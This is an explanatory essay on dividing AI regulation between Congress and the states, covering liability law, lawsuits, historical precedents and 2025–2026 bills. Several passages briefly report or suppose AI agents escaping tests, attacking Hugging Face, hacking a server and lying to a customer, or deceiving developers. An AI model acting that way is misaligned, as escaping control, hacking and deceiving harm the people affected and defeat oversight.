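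Negligence law requires people and companies to take reasonable care. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and damages a hospital's computers. The hospital would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the damage. Courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. If monitoring cost $1 million and would have cut the chance of a $50 million accident from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, it would have prevented $4 million of harm on average. A developer that skipped it would struggle to argue that it had taken reasonable care. If a court held one developer liable for this, others would have a strong reason to pay for monitoring.

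Consumer protection law can penalise a company for misleading the public about its tests, as California alleges OpenAI did. Product liability law can make a company pay for a defective design or a failure to warn. Under strict liability, the injured person doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. Product liability fits a released chatbot much better than experimental agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, because those agents weren't for sale.

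Several plaintiffs have already used these laws against OpenAI over ChatGPT. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, are suing for negligence and strict liability over ChatGPT's design, and for failure to warn, according to MLex's *OpenAI*. Florida sued in June 2026 under a consumer protection statute and for negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If these plaintiffs win, OpenAI may have to change how it trains the model, or at least how ChatGPT responds.

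Even a professional licensing law can end up regulating how an AI system is designed. McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, describes a case in which plaintiffs argued that OpenAI had in effect practised psychotherapy without a licence by designing ChatGPT to use clinical empathy. The firm calls the legal theories in such cases untested.

The wording of a federal split would determine whether these lawsuits could continue. The Great American AI Act would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model. California could probably continue its suit, because the Unfair Competition Law applies to businesses of every kind. Oddly, a California judge could then order changes to OpenAI's tests that the California legislature could no longer require. A legislature can at least write one rule for every developer and announce it in advance, while a judge usually acts after someone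 has been hurt and considers one company at a time.

If Congress left general law in place, developers would still face some of the patchwork they complain about, since juries in different states could disagree about what reasonable care requires. But if Congress preempted general law as well, the hospital in the example might have no one to sue unless Congress gave it a federal claim. As a compromise, Congress could give developers a defence if they met a detailed federal safety standard. That would be fair only if the standard was good and an agency checked that companies followed it.

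The nonprofits' lawsuit, filed on 12 November, asks for much more than California does. According to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. They also rely on the Unfair Competition Law, and they argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computers. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves.

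California allows private plaintiffs to sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI. Even if a judge accepts that, halting an industry would be a very broad order for one trial court to issue. Such an order would also fit Frazier's complaint far better than SB 53 does, because one California judge, applying California law, would decide whether anyone in the country got new models from these companies.

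General law can also push companies in the opposite direction. In September 2026, customers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown that made their subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). All four companies therefore face one lawsuit for continuing to develop new models and another for allegedly agreeing to slow down. Congress could resolve this conflict with a law specifying when companies must pause and when they may agree to do so.

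The threat of paying damages is also a poor way to prevent the largest disasters. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $5 trillion of damage could pay for a fifth of it at most, so it would have too little financial reason to avoid the accident. Insurance might not cover the rest. The nonprofits quote Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. General law is better suited to accidents the size of the Hugging Face attack, which a company can pay for and learn from.

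### Three ways to draw the line

Congress could divide authority by the stage a rule regulates, by the type of harm it is meant to prevent, or by who has to obey it. If it went by harm, Congress would handle catastrophic and national risks, while states would handle local ones. If it went by who has to obey, Congress would regulate frontier developers and states would regulate everyone else. The table shows who would regulate each case.

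| Rule | By stage | By type of harm | By who must obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish summaries of training data | Congress | Unclear | Congress for frontier developers, states for others |
| Stop companion chatbots from flattering users | Unclear | States | Depends on who runs the chatbot |
| Ban tools that make fake nude images | States | States | Depends on who offers the tool |
| Control fine-tuning for radiology | Unclear | States | States |
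| Supervise agents inside an AI company | Unclear | Congress | Congress |
| Refuse permission for a data centre | States | States | Depends on who is building it |
| Isolate dangerous tests | Congress | Congress | Congress |

Dividing authority by stage is simple for a pre-training run or a hospital's policy, but it doesn't work when a company uses one model to build another or keeps training a model after release. It also doesn't account for how much a rule affects other states. Congress would take over California's AB 2013 even though it changes almost nothing for Texans, and a state could keep a product rule even if it led a developer to retrain its model for everyone.

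Dividing authority by type of harm follows the economic theory more closely, because it makes Congress responsible for dangers that cross state borders. But regulators often can't tell in advance how large a harm will be. The attack on Hugging Face reached five customer datasets and fell far short of the $1 billion in damage that state laws treat as catastrophic. The same kind of attack on a power grid could easily have passed that amount. One flaw can also cause both national and local harm. A model that has learned to finish its task by any means might hack a server during a test and later lie to a customer in an Ohio shop. Congress would regulate the hacking and Ohio the lie, but the developer might have to fix both with the same training.

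Dividing state rules by who must obey them works very well for radiologists, teachers and public agencies, since states could regulate them without anyone having to decide whether a rule concerns development or adoption. It works badly for OpenAI, which both trains frontier models and sells ChatGPT directly to the public. Illinois could stop a small app company from offering AI therapy but couldn't stop OpenAI from doing the same, which would favour the largest companies. Congress could avoid this by exempting frontier developers only from state rules on how they build models, but courts would then again have to decide which rules those are.

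## How was authority divided over earlier technologies?

Congress has often shared authority over a technology with the states, but it has seldom divided that authority between building a product and using it. Car safety comes closest to this division. Nuclear power looks similar, except that federal control over safety lasts as long as a reactor runs. Congress divided authority over electricity, exhaust fumes and air travel in other ways.

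| Subject | Whose rules came first | When Congress drew the main line | What states kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Federal, from 1946 | 1954 | Whether a plant is needed and worth its cost, and land use |
| Car safety | State | 1966 | Drivers, registration and traffic |
| Electricity | City, then state from 1907 | 1935 | Retail sales, and transmission within the state |
| Vehicle emissions | California's, from the early 1960s | 1967 | A waiver that only California could seek |
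| Air travel | Both, for decades | 1958 for flight rules, 1978 for fares and routes | Airport zoning, liability for luggage and much else |

### Nuclear power

The federal government began with a monopoly on nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and run reactors under federal licences. The licensing agency, now called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), was responsible for safety but had no authority to decide whether a region needed another power station. State utility commissions, which had made that decision for decades, continued to make it.

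In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a proven way to dispose of spent fuel permanently. Two utilities sued, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ban in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). Justice Byron White wrote that the federal government regulates radiological safety, while states decide questions of need, reliability and cost. If spent fuel filled the storage pools, reactors might have to shut down, so a plant could be a bad investment even if it was safe. He concluded that Congress had left the states enough authority for nuclear power to be "slowed or even stopped for economic reasons".

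But White also wrote that a state could not ban plants because it thought they were unsafe. California's motive was open to doubt, since legislators had passed the ban as an alternative to a ballot measure that cited danger to people and land. The Court accepted the economic explanation anyway. White reasoned that legislators vote for many reasons, and that a state could get the same result by refusing a certificate to each new plant. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, would have let a state refuse nuclear power for any reason, including fear of a meltdown. He thought the state should decide whether to have a plant and the NRC should decide how to build and run it.

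Blackmun's version is much closer to what Frazier wants for AI. If Congress copied White's version, Illinois could ban AI therapy to protect therapists' incomes but not because it thought the chatbots were dangerous. Legislators would soon learn to give economic reasons for such bans. A federal agency would also control the safe operation of a diagnostic model inside an Ohio hospital, and Ohio could decide only whether the hospital could use one.

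The division of 1954 has lasted, though Congress amended the act in 1959 and 1965 and courts are still settling the division's limits. Virginia, which has the country's largest uranium deposit according to SCOTUSblog, banned uranium mining on private land in 1983. A mining company argued that the state's real aim was to control the safety of milling the ore and storing the waste, which is the NRC's job. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban six to three in *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), because the NRC's authority begins only once uranium has left the ground.

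Much like Virginia, a county that refuses a data centre withholds something an industry needs without regulating what the industry does with it. The R Street Institute (2025), which wants Congress to limit state AI laws, says that data centre permits could become "a formidable barrier" to investment, but it would leave them to state and local governments.

States have used their authority over nuclear power both to restrict it and to promote it. California's ban is still in force after half a century because the country has no permanent store for spent fuel, but legislators voted in August to study lifting part of it (Penn, 2026, *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*). Illinois has ended its own moratorium, and nine communities there are interested in hosting nuclear facilities (Dougherty, 2026, *These 9 Illinois communities say they're interested in new nuclear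 facilities*). New Jersey has given its regulators until mid-2028 to approve a project. Democratic governors are turning to nuclear power partly to supply electricity to data centres (Tomich, 2026, *Democratic governors turn to nuclear power as response to energy crunch*).

The nuclear example is good evidence that states can set the pace of adoption for a technology whose safety they don't regulate. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a nuclear plant stays in one place. In the 1970s a plant took 12 to 14 years to plan, and a utility could not build one without the state's approval. A shop in California needs no approval to use a chatbot, and the state can't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

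Federal oversight is also much stronger for nuclear power than for AI. When Congress opened nuclear power to private companies, the government already knew the technology better than anyone else. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that the NRC keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear facility. The federal office that tests AI models can examine one only if the developer agrees. Nuclear power is therefore a precedent for keeping states out of safety regulation once a strong federal regulator exists, and AI does not yet have one.

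### Cars, and cars that drive themselves

Frazier compares AI to cars and says California may license drivers but should not redesign the engine. States had registered cars and licensed drivers for decades before Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966. A federal agency now sets safety standards for new vehicles. Once a federal standard covers some aspect of a car's performance, such as its brakes, a state can't impose a different one on manufacturers. States still decide who may drive, how fast, and with how much insurance.

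That division works because a car and its driver are separate. But in a self-driving car, the software is both the driver and part of the product. To judge whether the software drives well enough for Chicago, Illinois has to ask about its design. Even a local problem can require changing the vehicle. San Francisco leaders want robotaxis to stay out of the way of fire engines, and they supported a federal bill that would set nationwide standards for this, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

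States have so far kept much of the control over whether self-driving vehicles can operate. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was mapping Chicago in November 2026 while a self-driving car bill was stalled in the Illinois legislature. Lawmakers were considering a pilot programme, and rideshare drivers were worried about their jobs (Shepherd (2026), *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls*). Other states are writing rules for driverless trucks, amid public wariness and some litigation (Chenoweth (2026), *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*). The American Trucking Associations, an industry group, backs a federal bill meant to keep vehicle safety rules the same in every state (Guthrie (2026), *ATA backs bill to preserve universal vehicle safety regulations*).

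The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, a bill in the U.S. House, would move much of this control to the federal government. A manufacturer would write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its vehicle is safe enough. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which describes an early draft, says states could not prohibit a vehicle if its manufacturer's safety case met the act's requirements. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, states would keep their rules on traffic, registration, inspection and insurance, and people could still sue under common law.

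An industry group that represents Waymo supports the bill, and unions oppose it (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026). In testimony for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, Brooks (2026) called some of the vehicle proposals before Congress "anti-consumer gifts to industry" that would eliminate state and local protections. A House panel approved the bill in February by 12 votes to 11. Representative Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no, though she expected both parties to agree on a law eventually (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). A separate proposal for commercial vehicles also relies on safety cases but would preempt less state law, according to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*.

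The SELF DRIVE Act would regulate the development of self-driving vehicles federally, as Frazier proposes for AI models. But it would also stop a state from keeping a vehicle off its roads, which is a decision about adoption. A similar law for chatbots would let a company with an adequate safety document sell AI therapy in Illinois even if the legislature objected. Supporters of the AI split who compare AI to cars need to explain why Congress should let states decide whether to allow therapy software but not robotaxis.

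They could answer that cars, unlike therapy sessions, cross state borders. That distinction is fair, but it supports dividing authority by how a rule affects other states instead of by whether it regulates development or adoption.

The older rules for cars are also a poor guide to frontier models because a model's safety is harder to test. Engineers can measure a car's stopping distance and get nearly the same result each time, but nobody has an equally reliable test of whether a model will deceive its developer or help someone make a pathogen. Developers may also discover some of a new model's abilities only after releasing it.

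### Electricity, exhaust fumes and air fares

Early power companies used direct current, which they could send only a few miles, so cities did most of the regulating. Alternating current let companies sell power over much longer distances, and states began to take over regulation in 1907. Courts then struck down state rules on sales of electricity across state lines. Congress responded with the Federal Power Act of 1935, about half a century after American homes first had electric power. The act put a federal commission in charge of interstate transmission and wholesale sales (sales to companies that resell the power) and left sales to the final customer to the states.

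Congress could divide authority over AI in the same way. In the earlier example, where a Texas firm uses a Washington State developer's model to offer a legal assistant in New York, Congress would regulate the developer's sale to the firm, and New York would regulate the firm's sales to its customers. Courts might find this division easier to apply than one between development and use, because they would only have to determine who the buyer was.

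But OpenAI also sells ChatGPT directly to the public, so New York would have authority over a frontier developer's most widely used products. Electricity regulators also dealt mostly with prices, whereas a model that can help make a weapon is dangerous whether a business or a student buys it. Congress was under different pressure in 1935 too, because the courts had left interstate electricity sales without a regulator. Since the pork case, the courts have given states more room to regulate products sold within their borders.

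Authority over vehicle emissions was settled much faster. California set the country's first limits in the early 1960s because of smog over Los Angeles. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe how carmakers first opposed the limits, then argued that California was a special case and no other state needed them. When New York and Pennsylvania began to consider their own limits, the carmakers asked for a national standard. Congress authorised federal limits in 1965 and overrode state ones in 1967, but let California apply for a waiver to keep stricter rules. The industry could accept this arrangement because it faced two standards rather than many.

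Congress later let other states adopt California's standards. The arrangement is still in dispute. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions cancelling several of California's waivers, and the state sued.

A waiver could be a useful compromise for disclosure rules. Congress could set a national rule and let one state require more, such as a yearly audit, without making companies follow fifty different rules. A waiver would work badly for rules on training, because a carmaker can build a separate version for California, but a developer would probably train one model to the stricter standard. California also had a local reason for its emissions rules, since Los Angeles had unusually bad smog, but it can't claim a similar special danger from a pandemic, which would spread everywhere.

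The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is the best precedent for people who want fewer rules at every level. Congress reduced federal control of fares and routes, and barred states from making their own rules on airlines' "rates, routes, or services". It wanted to rely on competition instead. This shows that Congress can reasonably preempt state law without replacing it with a detailed federal rule.

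But Congress did this after decades of regulating airlines, so it knew what it was giving up. It also kept federal safety rules. In 1958, Congress had responded to collisions between military and civilian aircraft flying under separate rules by creating the agency that became the Federal Aviation Administration. An airline that charges too much can lose passengers to a cheaper one. Competition does much less to protect people from a model that assists a terrorist, because the victims are not the developer's customers. The airline law is thus a reasonable guide for state rules on the price of AI services but a poor one for rules on catastrophic risk.

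For food labels, Congress wrote strict rules that states could enforce but not change. When many states were considering labelling bills in the late 1980s, manufacturers had asked Congress for uniform rules, and state officials feared that distant federal enforcement would be weak. The same arrangement for frontier AI would give a developer one standard and let California's attorney general sue if a federal office ignored violations. Attorneys general might still interpret the standard differently, so some of the burden on companies would remain.

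### Should Congress divide authority step by step?

Bullock (2025) argues in *AI Federalism* that the United States has only ever divided authority over an important new technology through a long exchange between states, Congress, agencies and courts. Congress preempted fairly narrow kinds of state law after it had worked out how it wanted to regulate. He thinks this was the only sensible method, because nobody can foresee what a technology will need.

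Airport noise is one of Bullock's examples. It affects interstate travel, a federal concern, and the sleep of people who live near the runway, a local one. Legislators could not have divided authority over it well a few years after the first flight, because modern airports and jet engines didn't exist yet. He also imagines an early ban on state laws about electricity, which would have required federal officials to license electricians and decide which towns should bury their power lines.

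Bullock also argues that if Congress bans state laws early, it loses evidence about which rules help and which are a nuisance, and has less reason to write a federal law. A bad state law can even help the case for preemption, as Colorado's did before it took effect. Bullock would therefore limit any preemption to what the accompanying federal rules cover.

He still thinks that in an ideal world Congress would be the main regulator of frontier development. Fu and Phillips-Robins, who reach similar conclusions about the history, call a split between development and deployment "one natural place to start". The history is evidence against trying to settle the whole division of authority at once.

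Bullock's "only ever" is a little too strong. Congress can sometimes divide authority early, as it did for nuclear power in 1954, before a private nuclear industry existed. That basic division has held for more than seventy years, though later amendments and court cases refined it. But the task was easier in 1954 because states already had a working system for regulating utilities and Congress was creating a demanding system of federal licences. Many people who want early preemption for AI would strongly oppose requiring a licence to train a model.

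The R Street Institute sees the same history as a reason for Congress to act quickly. It argues that Congress acted to protect national markets in railroads, aviation, the internet and other industries, and that each time Congress overrode conflicting state laws to some degree. It expects confusion and cost to grow until Congress does the same for AI. But it agrees with Bullock that Congress should proceed in steps, and would start with a basic federal framework and add to it over months and years. The two differ mainly over how much state law Congress should override in the first step.

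The best argument for a large first step is that AI is moving quickly. Only about half of American homes had electricity by 1925, more than forty years after the first one did, so legislators had time to correct their mistakes. ChatGPT had been out for less than three years when Bullock wrote. He concedes that a polarised Congress may find narrow, repeated preemption harder than it was in the twentieth century, and that early rules can lock an industry into a bad path. If one state passed a rule that delayed every frontier model, waiting even a few years for Congress to act could be very harmful.

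Congress has sometimes moved faster than its reputation suggests. In 2014, Vermont passed a law that required labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after the law took effect in 2016, President Obama signed a federal law that replaced it with a much weaker standard, though this was still two years after Vermont acted. The federal law was helped by industry alarm over similar proposals pending in about half the states. It also helped that experts broadly agreed the food posed no extra risk, whereas they have no such agreement about frontier AI.

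Fu and Phillips-Robins think the best time to preempt is after state laws have begun to conflict but before they become entrenched. It is still early by that test for rules on development, because a company can comply with the laws of California, New York and Illinois with one model and some extra paperwork. Waiting therefore does little harm for now. It would do much more if a state revived the limits on release that California and New York dropped. Congress could prepare for that by preempting only such limits and leaving the duties to publish and report in place.

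If Congress is too slow to remove a bad state law, it will probably also be too slow to give states their authority back when a new danger appears and no federal rule covers it. The airline preemption of 1978 is still in force. Bullock suggests that preemption of narrow categories of AI law might last two years, since even three may be too long at the current pace. With an expiry date, states would regain their authority if Congress did nothing, though companies would have to plan for the possible return of state rules.

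## How have the White House and Congress proposed to divide the roles?

The first federal ban on state AI laws to come close to passing would have lasted ten years and covered rules on both development and use. Later proposals mostly left states more power and placed more requirements on AI companies. By early December 2026, the main frontier AI bills in Congress would have let states keep stronger laws.

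| Proposal | State laws it would override | What states would keep | New federal duties for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all AI-specific laws, for ten years | Laws that help AI spread | None |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly | Their laws, unless a court strikes them down | None |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of any model, for three years | General laws and rules on use | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits twice a year |
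| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Fewer than the June draft | More than under the June draft | Similar duties, under a new Commerce Department official |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | State AI laws, though negotiators published no text | Unsettled | A duty of care, and a federal power to block releases |
| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 | No stronger state laws | Power to go further than Congress | Federal safety standards and tests, and a power to block releases |

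### The moratorium and the executive order

The House of Representatives passed the moratorium in May 2025 as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget package. It would have stopped states from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI, as quoted by Bullock. But states could have kept laws that made AI easier to build or use, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. For example, Utah could have kept relaxing its rules for software that renews prescriptions, while Illinois could not have enforced a ban on AI therapy.

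The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the National Small Business Association supported the moratorium because they wanted consistent national rules. The GW Regulatory Studies Center reports that seventeen Republican governors and forty state attorneys general opposed it. Senators shortened the moratorium to five years, exempted general laws from it and tied it to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had supported the idea, still turned against it. She wanted Congress to pass laws on children's online safety and privacy before it stopped states from regulating. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

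Most supporters had defended the moratorium by saying that Congress would write national rules later, Bullock recalls, not by arguing for deregulation. Senators therefore had to give up existing state laws in return for a promise. Republicans tried again that November by adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. They then gave up, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

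President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 put pressure on the states, though it could not cancel any state law. It created the Justice Department's litigation task force, directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with laws on the list. It also directed White House advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws.

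The order named three subjects that the draft law should leave to the states: child safety, data centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions applied only to the draft law, so the task force could still sue over a state child safety law. They also don't match the line between development and adoption. Child safety rules and data centre permits can both affect training, and the order didn't expressly protect state rules on how doctors or employers use AI.

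In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but preserve some state authority, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. A rule on hiring software can be as burdensome as a rule on training AI models, so Congress could also override many of the laws on AI use that Frazier would leave to the states under this test.

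### What should Congress give in exchange?

In 2025, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, proposed requiring frontier developers to follow federal transparency rules slightly stronger than those in state law. In return, Congress would preempt for three years state laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, mandatory disclosures and mental health.

A large developer could easily accept these terms, since it already publishes most of what the transparency rules would require and would no longer face various state rules on its products. People who want more transparency would get a national rule without having to win state by state. But Ball's trade divides authority almost the opposite way from Frazier's proposal, because most of the state laws it would remove concern products and their uses, which Frazier would leave to the states.

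Bullock thinks the trade strikes roughly the right balance, though he doesn't say whether Congress should adopt it. He objects mainly to the mental health category. He believes Ball meant it to cover laws on AI therapy, such as the one in Illinois, but its wording would also block future state laws that are mostly local and either harmless or useful.

Bullock argues that Congress should preempt state law only on the subjects that its new federal rules cover. If Congress protected whistleblowers and required developers to publish safety frameworks, it could override the parts of SB 53 that do the same, but it would have no reason to override state laws on self-driving cars. A more thorough federal system could justify broader preemption. If Congress wants a subject to go unregulated at every level, Bullock thinks it should make that decision openly, and for a category of law it understands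 well.

Under this rule, people would rarely lose a state protection without getting a federal one. But the rule would not stop the state laws that worry Frazier most. If Congress preempted state rules on transparency and audits, and New York then banned a kind of training data, the ban would survive because no federal rule covered the subject. Bullock wants Congress to deal with bad state laws as they appear, but developers may have trained their next models under New York's ban before Congress acts.

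### The Great American AI Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill, according to Bullock. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, decided to support one because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos. On 4 June 2026 they and four colleagues released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before introducing a bill. It came closer than any other proposal to enacting the split between development and adoption.

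Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* quotes a description of the state laws the bill would displace as those "targeting the development of AI models". The draft's wording is "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". No earlier preemption law has used the phrase "specifically regulating", so a court might look only at a state law's stated subject, or it might look at the law's practical effect.

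Bullock expects courts to look at a state law's practical effect, because they have read similar federal laws that way. In National Meat Association v. Harris (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork. Federal law stops states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the Court found that the sales ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". The state's later pork law survived in Ross, where the producers had no such federal statute to rely on. The Great American AI Act would therefore let developers challenge a state law because of its effect on training, an argument that is much harder to win under the dormant Commerce Clause.

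The number of state laws the draft would displace is disputed. Roll Call reports that, besides AB 2013 and the three frontier laws, Trahan's office listed part of another California law, which covers watermarks for AI content. The office said state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards.

Bullock's longer list also includes Colorado's replacement for its first AI law, some California privacy rules on automated decisions, and Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes. He is less sure about state laws that protect children from chatbots, such as Idaho's. They regulate the companies that run chatbots, but a company might have to change how it trains the model to comply. The essay written in reply to Bullock took a narrower view of what the draft would displace.

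Even on a narrow reading, the draft's ban on state laws covers the development of any AI model, while its federal safety duties apply only to frontier models from developers with more than $50 million in revenue. If a small company in Texas built an image generator for illegal deepfakes, the federal duties would not apply to it, and Texas could no longer enforce its rule against building such a system. Prosecutors could still use general criminal law, but no federal rule on AI development would replace Texas's rule.

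The draft would require more of frontier developers than state law does. Its requirements for safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports are much like California's, but large developers would also have to hire a licensed auditor within a year of enactment and repeat the audit every six months. The federal testing office would license the auditors, revoke the licences of bad ones and write rules on conflicts of interest. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for that office, about ten times what it now receives, and move it out of the standards agency NIST.

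Bullock considers this a large improvement on Illinois's audits. Illinois requires developers to choose and pay their own auditors, and its law does not explicitly empower the state to write detailed rules for the programme. He fears that auditors would compete to cause their clients the least trouble. He also points to xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a short, general framework. California has no realistic way to demand a better one, but the draft would let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality.

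The draft would also allow larger fines, up to $1 million per violation. Each day would count separately, so a violation that lasted 100 days could bring fines of up to $100 million. The office could fine a developer for refusing to hire an auditor, but Bullock sees a gap in enforcement because the draft is unclear about what happens if the auditor finds the developer's safeguards inadequate. The draft's whistleblower protection is also weak because it covers employees who report violations of federal law but not those who report a serious danger that is legal.

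The ban on state development laws and the federal office's powers would both end three years after enactment. If the audits began at the end of the first year, developers would undergo about five before the office lost its authority. The expiry date would force Congress to look at the results, but three years is a short time to build a regulator and judge its work.

Obernolte argued that the draft would promote innovation and protect Americans from new risks. NetChoice, a technology industry group, supported the effort but objected that the audits could expose trade secrets. The strongest opposition came from groups that want more regulation. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's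 *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts.

The objection to the draft's ceiling is stronger for future state laws than for current ones, since the federal audits would be more frequent and more demanding than those in Illinois. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good. He expects the risks to become harder to deny between 2027 and 2029, when states might, without the ceiling, pass laws that had no chance in 2026.

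### What did the FRONTIER Act narrow?

Seven weeks later, on 23 July 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with two other Republicans and two other Democrats. It kept the parts of the June draft that dealt with the Commerce Department. A new under secretary for AI security would write the rules, license auditors and evaluate incident reports, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). State attorneys general could choose to receive those reports. The duties would increase with the size of the developer.

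The sponsors narrowed the bill's preemption of state rules in response to comments, according to *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would set national standards for transparency, audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. A bill that preempted state rules only on these subjects would come close to the trade Bullock recommended.

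Bullock's change of mind is some evidence that the narrowing was substantial. He had opposed the June draft because of its preemption, but he called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he still saw flaws. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, liked the July bill because he thought it would put oversight on the few companies at the frontier and leave everyone else alone.

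AVERI, which works on AI auditing, welcomed the bill but wanted to be sure that Congress would not displace state laws before the federal replacements were ready. If a federal law overrode Illinois's audit requirement on the day the president signed it, and the Commerce Department then took 18 months to license its first auditors, no law would require an audit during those months. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty took effect. Companies would have to follow state rules for a little longer, which seems a small burden, since they would already be complying with them.

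The narrower bill was less useful to people who wanted states out of development altogether. If it preempted state law only on the subjects that federal rules covered, a state could still regulate training data or other parts of development. But it would give its Republican sponsors one national set of frontier rules in place of several overlapping ones.

### The Senate talks

In September 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar discussed a stricter federal law with broader preemption. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them to prevent catastrophic risks, according to Stan. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic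 Risks* (2026) reports that the senators also considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

A power to block releases resembles the rule that California's governor vetoed in SB 1047 and New York removed from the RAISE Act. A federal version would apply to the whole country by design, and people in every state could vote for some of the legislators responsible. That answers Frazier's objection about consent, though if the federal government blocked a useful model by mistake, it would keep that model from everyone in the country.

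The draft would override state AI laws, but the senators had not published text showing which ones. Under Bullock's rule, a federal duty to prevent catastrophes could justify displacing the state frontier laws but not Illinois's therapy ban, because a rule meant to stop biological attacks would not protect a patient who gets bad advice from a chatbot. The negotiators also disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models.

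Two other senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. A few days earlier, Gold (2026) had reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week.

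On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and AI safety groups wrote to Senate leaders to oppose trading strong state laws for weaker federal standards. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They argued that companies had not been open about how often they lost control of unreleased models. California later made a similar accusation against OpenAI in court.

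### The turn to a federal floor

Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published their outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, about two weeks after the midterm elections. The act would leave room for stronger state laws and have outsiders check AI companies' work, according to Jacobs's office. It would also require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

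A fuller discussion draft followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared it on 4 December with the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act. All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without preempting stronger state laws. None of the three came from the Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks.

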